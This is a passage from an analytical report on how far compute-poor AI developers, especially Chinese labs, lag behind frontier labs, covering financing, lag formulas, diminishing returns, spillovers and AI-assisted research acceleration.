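Anthropic, which is among those who want stricter controls, describes two scenarios for 2028, one in which tighter controls give democracies a commanding lead and one in which looser rules leave China close to the frontier. Anthropic has a commercial interest in the argument because it competes with the Chinese developers that these controls would weaken. But its estimate of Huawei's output, which The Decoder quotes as 4% of Nvidia's in 2026 and 2% in 2027, is in line with Epoch AI's.

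Estimates of the current gap also vary because they count different things. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) puts US compute at nine times China's, while Rhodium Group's figures for the near future start at six or seven times. Huawei produces about 1/25 as much compute as Nvidia each year, but China's total also includes foreign chips that it bought, rented or smuggled.

A country's total compute may also matter less than how much of it goes to one developer. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* describes a scenario in which China starts pooling its compute in 2026 and eventually gives most of its chips to a single national project. Such a project could rival one American company even if China's total remained far smaller than America's. At Parrack's ratio, the project would have at most a ninth of America's compute, which is similar to the 10% to 15% of the world's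 total that OpenAI had at the end of 2025. But OpenAI has been growing faster than the industry, so pooling becomes less effective the longer China waits. Pooling would also leave less compute for other Chinese developers and for serving users.

### Money for late entrants

A late entrant in America or Europe can rent Nvidia's best chips, so its main limit is money. Even a tenth of OpenAI's planned compute budget for 2026 is $5 billion. Chinese companies are limited by both money and export controls. According to Brookings, Alibaba plans to invest over $53 billion in AI across three years, while four American companies planned to invest $650 billion in 2026 alone. China's six leading AI companies earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*.

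A developer can get large amounts of compute before it has the revenue to pay for them, as Anthropic has done. In November 2025, when its annualized revenue was under $9 billion, Anthropic announced a $50 billion building programme. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traced nearly $50 billion of debt behind the plan. In the largest deal, investors agreed to lend $34.5 billion to a separate company that buys Google's AI chips and leases them to Anthropic. If Anthropic stops paying, the lenders can recover money by selling the chips. Broadcom, which supplies the chips, covers much of any remaining loss on $30 billion of the debt.

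Broadcom's promise made the debt cheaper. The largest part, $24 billion, pays 5.75% interest, while the $4.5 billion without Broadcom's backing pays 8.5%. On $24 billion, that difference would come to $660 million a year. Some of the difference exists because the unbacked lenders are repaid last. A start-up without a supplier's backing would have to pay more or borrow less.

A follower could also rent capacity rather than pay to build its own data centre. Reflection, a young American developer, already rents chips at Colossus 2, the world's largest data centre, which Anthropic and SpaceXAI also use.

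Epoch AI concludes that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit on compute at the frontier. Frontier companies' revenue has grown fast enough to reassure lenders. Anthropic's annualized revenue passed $47 billion by May 2026, and *An update on AI’s most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) reports that OpenAI's annualized revenue tripled in a year to more than $40 billion. Lenders' confidence in these two companies is weak evidence that a late entrant with few customers could get similar loans.

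## Models of catching up: diminishing returns, spillovers and AI-assisted research

A follower with a tenth of the leader's compute could be a few months or several years behind. The gap depends on how fast both sides improve, how much the follower learns from the leader, and how much the leader's models speed up the leader's research. Formal models show which assumptions matter, but they can't settle these points.

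### From a compute gap to a lag

Suppose the leader's effective compute grows by a factor g each year and the follower's is always 1/k of it. The follower reaches the leader's present level once its own effective compute has grown k-fold, which takes

lag = ln k / ln g years

With k = 10 and g = 15, the lag is 2.30/2.71 = 0.85 years, or about ten months. A g of 15 combines fivefold yearly growth in training compute with a threefold yearly gain from better methods and data, which is near the low end of the measured rates. A tenfold gain from methods and data would raise g to 50 and shorten the lag to about seven months. If distillation makes the follower's compute three times as effective and doesn't help the leader, k falls to 3.3 and, with g still at 15, the lag falls to about five months.

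The lag stays the same from year to year while the absolute gap in compute grows. A leader with 7e26 FLOP and a follower with 7e25 are 6.3e26 FLOP apart. After two years of fivefold annual growth, they are 1.6e28 FLOP apart, and the follower is still ten months behind.

A change in either side's growth rate matters more in the long run than a one-off gain. If the follower's effective compute grows only tenfold a year while the leader's grows 15-fold, the forward-looking lag starts at 12 months and lengthens by about two months every year. If the follower's compute grows 20-fold a year instead, it closes a tenfold gap in eight years, or in about four if it also has the threefold advantage from distillation.

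A speedup by the leader is harder to detect. Suppose the leader doubles its pace. The backward-looking lag stays the same for the first ten months, because the follower is still repeating progress the leader made at its old pace. After that, the lag grows by six months a year. The forward-looking lag starts growing immediately, by one year for each year the leader keeps up the faster pace.

The formula is easy to fit to a measured lag but hard to test. Kimi K3's estimated training compute was about 3% of GPT-6 Astra's. With k = 33, the formula gives a lag of more than 15 months, but general indices put Kimi K3 one to six months behind the frontier of July 2026. Perhaps the leading models at that time had used much less compute than Astra, or Moonshot gained a lot from distillation, or the indices overstated its model's capabilities. Nobody outside the companies knows k well enough to tell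 which explanation is right.

### Which efficiency gains help the follower more

In *Keeping up with the GPTs*, Epoch AI judges every way of saving compute by whether it helps the follower more than the leader. A method that doubles everyone's compute efficiency leaves k at 10 and the lag at ten months. A lab with little compute can invent better methods, copy the leader's, or train on the leader's outputs. Only inventing better methods can take it past the leader, although getting close in the other two ways makes overtaking easier.

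Epoch AI thinks leading laboratories are more likely to innovate faster than compute-poor ones, partly because they can run more experiments and pay better. It puts early-career research salaries at around $350,000 at OpenAI and Anthropic, and $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. Google and OpenAI also produced many of the biggest advances, including modern Transformer language models and reasoning models. Compute-poor laboratories might still invent more, because scarcity pushes them to look for savings and a risky idea that fails wastes less compute in a small training run than in a huge one. DeepSeek, for instance, developed a form of attention that needs less memory and a form of reinforcement learning that needs less compute.

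Barnett's finding that about half of the innovations he studied needed very little compute is the best evidence that a tenfold compute gap is less than a tenfold handicap in research. But a follower that publishes its inventions, as DeepSeek does, gives up the advantage they bring.

Copying can be quick, partly because a rival's success proves that a result is possible. Epoch AI notes that a small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's protein-structure model, within seven months of its release and with limited public information. But leaders also copy, especially from open models, and researchers move in both directions between leaders and followers.

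The lag formula also shows how little copying can achieve by itself. It already assumes that the follower has all the leader's methods. If the follower gets each method d years late, and methods improve by a factor a each year, the lag becomes

lag = (ln k + d ln a) / ln g years

With a = 3, a six-month delay in copying new methods lengthens the follower's lag from about ten months to twelve and a half. Instant copying would remove the extra two and a half months, but the ten-month lag from having less compute would remain. A follower that learned a new method on release day would still need time to train a model with it.

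Distillation helps the follower more than the leader, but probably not enough to close a tenfold gap. Epoch AI therefore concludes that compute-poor laboratories probably can't compete at the frontier, though it says another breakthrough as large as reasoning models could change that.

This test applies only to keeping pace with a moving leader. Savings that everyone shares still bring GPT-5's fixed level closer for a follower.

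### Why capabilities spread while leaders stay ahead

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, describe two effects of cheaper training. The access effect is that a given level of performance costs less each year, so more developers can reach it. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard set of photographs, cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. The performance effect is that a given budget buys better performance each year, which also helps developers with the largest budgets. *Social and Governance Implications of Improved Data Efficiency* (2020) made the same distinction for data.

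If an ability appears only above a certain level of performance, then as efficiency improves, the largest investor reaches that level first, followed by a mid-sized company and then a hobbyist. By the time the hobbyist gets there, the largest investor has moved well beyond it. The same progress therefore lets followers match an old model and keeps the leader ahead of them.

The pattern does not hold when performance has a ceiling. Software could read handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy by the early 2000s, so the leaders had almost nothing left to gain and everyone else could catch up. But a small advantage can still be very valuable when rivals compete directly, as in financial trading. Pilz and colleagues also expected leaders to keep more of their methods secret, which would spread efficiency gains less evenly than in their basic model.

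### Meek models

Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, argue that diminishing returns to compute will eventually bring even very small developers close to the frontier. They compare a leader whose spending rises every year with a "meek" developer that always spends $1,000 on training. Both benefit from cheaper hardware and better methods. Loss depends on effective compute C:

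L = 1.7 + 1070 / C^0.155

Hardware gives 1.4 times more computation per dollar each year, and better methods make each operation worth 2.8 times more. The meek developer's effective compute therefore grows 3.9-fold a year. The leader also spends 3.57 times more each year, so its effective compute grows 14-fold. If both start with C₀, the difference in loss after t years is

ΔL = 1070 × [(3.9^t × C₀)^−0.155 − (14^t × C₀)^−0.155]

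Both terms shrink towards zero, the leader's faster. The difference starts at zero, rises while the leader pulls away, and falls once the leader has little reducible loss left. Setting its derivative to zero puts the peak at

t = ln(ln 14 / ln 3.9) / (0.155 × ln 3.57) ≈ 3.3 years

The table applies the formula with C₀ = 1e20 FLOP, roughly what Gundlach and colleagues assume $1,000 buys. The fourth column gives their measure of how different the models would seem, which is the average number of tokens of human text after which an ideal judge, comparing the two models' predictions, could tell which was better with a 5% chance of error. The last column applies the backward-looking lag to the same model.

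| Years | Leader's spending, relative to the meek developer's | Difference in loss | Tokens needed to tell them apart | Meek developer's lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.3 | 70 times | 0.20 | 13 | 1.6 years |
| 10 | 340,000 times | 0.09 | 30 | 4.8 years |
| 20 | 110 billion times | 0.01 | 220 | 9.6 years |

The meek developer therefore converges on the leader in loss but falls further behind in time. People who disagree about whether small developers are catching up may be using different measures of the gap.

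The last row is impossible, since the leader would be spending $110 trillion on one training run, about as much as the world economy produces in a year. The leader's spending has to slow long before then, which would help the meek developer. But the timing also depends heavily on the exponent, and the shallower curve that Kaplan's team found in 2020 would delay the peak from three years to nine or ten.

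DeepSeek and Moonshot are in a better position than the meek developer because their budgets grow. If a follower always has a tenth of the leader's effective compute, the difference in loss shrinks from the start. With g = 15 and the same exponent, it halves about every 20 months.

The real-world evidence in the paper is mixed. The best model sold at $0.50 to $1 per million tokens has quickly closed in on the best model at any price, but among models with the same number of parameters, the gap looks constant or even growing. Buyers of cheap models benefit from falling running costs as well as better training, so the price comparison is a poor guide to what a developer can train.

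Gundlach and colleagues are also unsure whether their argument applies to reinforcement learning. The argument works because there is a limit to what a model can learn about predicting human text. A model that learns from its own attempts can go beyond what people have written, and nobody knows how far.

### Convergence depends on the measure

The same research group returned to the question a year later. Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, call a measure of performance "meek" if the gap between two developers eventually vanishes, even though one's compute grows exponentially faster. In symbols, for any yearly growth factors b > a > 1 and any starting compute C₀,

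P(b^t × C₀) − P(a^t × C₀) → 0 as t grows

where P(C) is the performance that compute C buys. They call a measure "mighty" if some gap remains.

Every measure with an upper limit, such as a test score that can't exceed 100%, is meek, because both developers approach the same limit. For measures without a limit, the result depends on whether they grow more slowly than log log C. After t years the logarithms of the two developers' compute are t ln b + ln C₀ and t ln a + ln C₀. Their ratio approaches ln b / ln a, so the difference between the developers' values of log log C approaches a constant, ln(ln b / ln a). The gap in a measure therefore shrinks to zero if the measure grows more slowly than log log C, but not if it grows as fast or faster, provided that its growth is reasonably regular.

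Almost any capability has measures of both kinds. For example, if a model must get every step of a task right and its error rate per step is ε, the longest task it completes half the time has about 0.69/ε steps. Suppose a follower with a tenth of the leader's compute makes 1.51 times as many errors, the ratio the loss formula gave for reducible loss.

| | Leader | Follower | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
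| Now: success per step | 99% | 98.5% | 0.5 points |
| Now: longest task | 69 steps | 46 steps | 23 steps |
| After errors fall tenfold: success per step | 99.9% | 99.85% | 0.05 points |
| After errors fall tenfold: longest task | 693 steps | 459 steps | 234 steps |

The gap in success per step shrinks to a tenth, while the gap in task length grows tenfold. Fogelson and colleagues give the example of two software engineers. One checks an AI agent's work every few hours and wants fewer mistakes in each stretch, so the cheaper model soon becomes good enough. The other wants the agent to work alone for as long as possible, so will keep paying for the better model.

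In chess, the value of a better engine depends on the opponent. Any cheap smartphone can now beat the world champion, so the best engine has no useful advantage over a modest one against people, but the stronger engine can still win when the two play each other. Even a tiny lead also matters when only first place pays, as with a contract that goes to the best model.

The ECI is one of the measures on which leader and follower don't converge, because it rises linearly with the logarithm of compute. A follower that always has a tenth of the leader's compute therefore stays the same number of points behind, despite diminishing returns.

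Fogelson and colleagues warn that convergence can take a long time and that the gap usually widens first. They also warn that followers improve more slowly if leaders keep their methods secret, although followers still converge on bounded measures as long as some progress is shared.

### Leaders that use AI to do research

Developers produce progress in methods, increasingly with the help of their own AI systems, but all these models of catching up take that progress as given. Pilz and colleagues suggested in a 2023 footnote that leaders with better AI systems could run more automated researchers and pull further ahead. In April 2026, Epoch AI described the effect as perhaps noticeable but not yet game-changing, and thought that would probably change within a few years.

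METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) describes eleven weeks of work at the company, during which METR interviewed about fifteen employees and reviewed internal data. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

Estimates of how much Anthropic's progress has sped up are very uncertain. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores on Anthropic's own version of the ECI rose 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% range of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from every developer, it got 1.4. The lower figure could mean that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate its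 acceleration, or that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than others do. METR wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3.

*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the current acceleration. METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of it, though other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) converts this estimate into a 1.7-fold speed-up from AI alone (2^0.8).

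Doubling the pace of progress would require much faster improvement in methods and data than raising it 1.4 times. On an index that is linear in log effective compute, doubling the pace means squaring g, from 15 to 225. If training compute still grew fivefold a year, methods and data would have to improve 45-fold a year instead of threefold. At 1.4 times the old pace, they would have to improve about ninefold. A 45-fold yearly improvement would be extraordinary, but a ninefold one is within the range researchers had already estimated for earlier years.

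Outsiders can't check most of the evidence, because Anthropic removed the majority of what METR found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers", so it evidently thinks followers could use that information.

The acceleration may also continue. Lorica reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop it from increasing over the next year. Cotra (2026) writes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Lifland and colleagues now expect AI that can replace a company's best human researchers to arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. If they are right, a company's number of researchers will depend on how many copies of a model it can run, and a follower with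 a tenth of the leader's compute will have roughly a tenth as many researchers.

### A follower that learns from the leader

Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models a follower that does its own research and also picks up the leader's methods. He built the model to study agreements between countries to pause AI development, but it applies to any pair of developers. In its simplest form, the follower's speed is

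speed = a + δG

where a is the progress from its own research, G is the capability gap, and δ is the fraction of the gap that it closes each month by learning from the leader. Gan calls this learning diffusion. It is fast when the gap is wide and fades as the gap closes.

If the leader stops, the follower catches up after

T = ln(1 + u) / δ months, with u = δG₀/a

where G₀ is the gap at the moment the leader stops and u compares diffusion with the follower's own research. A follower six months behind takes more than six months to draw level, because it gradually runs out of things to copy.

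Gan takes his main figures from the AI Futures Project, which judged that the follower would be four to eight months behind and would need about a year to catch up if the leader stopped. With a six-month lag, the formula implies that about 80% of the follower's progress comes from diffusion. The share would be 94% with a four-month lag and 58% with an eight-month lag. These percentages depend on the project's judgement about a hypothetical race, so they don't measure how much real followers learn from leaders.

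In the fuller version of the model, where better AI speeds up research, the follower's own research runs at 13% of the leader's pace at the same level of capability. Gan assumes that research speed grows with the square root of research compute, so a follower with a tenth of the leader's compute would work at about 32% of the leader's pace. His results for followers at 27% and 42% suggest that this follower would catch a leader that had stopped advancing in eight or nine months instead of twelve. Halving the rate of diffusion in the main version lengthens the catch-up time to about 15 months.

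A follower can't count on the leader stopping. If the leader advances at a steady speed v, the gap settles at (v − a)/δ, where a is the speed of the follower's own research and δ is the rate at which it closes the gap by learning from the leader. Learning faster from the leader narrows the gap, but the follower overtakes only if its own research is faster than the leader's progress (a > v).

### When feedback would outrun spillovers

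Gan's simple equation can be used to calculate how the gap changes if the leader doubles its speed, as METR estimates Anthropic did. The unit of capability here is one month of progress at the leader's old speed. For a follower that was keeping pace six months behind and would need a year to catch up if the leader stopped, a = 0.2 and δ = 0.133. When the leader's speed rises from 1 to 2, the gap grows from 6 to 12 within a year and settles at about 13.5.

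The capability gap more than doubles, but the follower's lag in time stays between about five and seven months. The leader now moves twice as fast, so it covers the wider gap in about the same time as before, and the wider gap gives the follower more to learn. If the leader's speed doubled every year, the same equation would still give a lag of about six months, but the capability gap would also double every year.

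This result depends on the assumption that diffusion speeds up without limit as the gap widens, which seems doubtful. A follower needs compute to test and apply what it learns, and having ten times as many ideas to learn from doesn't give it more chips. Leaders are also becoming more secretive and are making their models harder to distil.

If there is a limit, the arithmetic changes. When the leader moves at m times its old pace and the follower can manage only n times, the backward-looking lag eventually grows by

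12 × (1 − n/m) months a year

A leader moving at twice its old pace gains three months a year on a follower that speeds up to 1.5 times the old pace, and six months on one that doesn't speed up. At 1.4 times the old pace, the leader would gain about three and a half months a year on a follower that didn't speed up. So feedback from AI-assisted research widens the lead faster than spillovers narrow it when followers can no longer match the leader's acceleration, because the methods stay secret or take too much compute to use.

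Followers also get some of the speed-up directly, because they can pay to use the leaders' released models to write code and run experiments. They can use their own models too, as Moonshot did when it optimized its software with an early version of Kimi K3. The leaders' advantage is that they have unreleased models and the compute to run many more copies.

Measured lags provide a rough check. A follower that was six months behind in October 2025 and did not speed up would have been nine months behind by October 2026 if the frontier had moved twice as fast as before, and nearly eight months behind if it had moved 1.4 times as fast. The measured lags that month were about three months for Kimi K3.1 Pro on a general index and six to seven months for GLM-5.3 on hacking. Followers therefore seem to have sped up too, although these measurements probably understate the lags.
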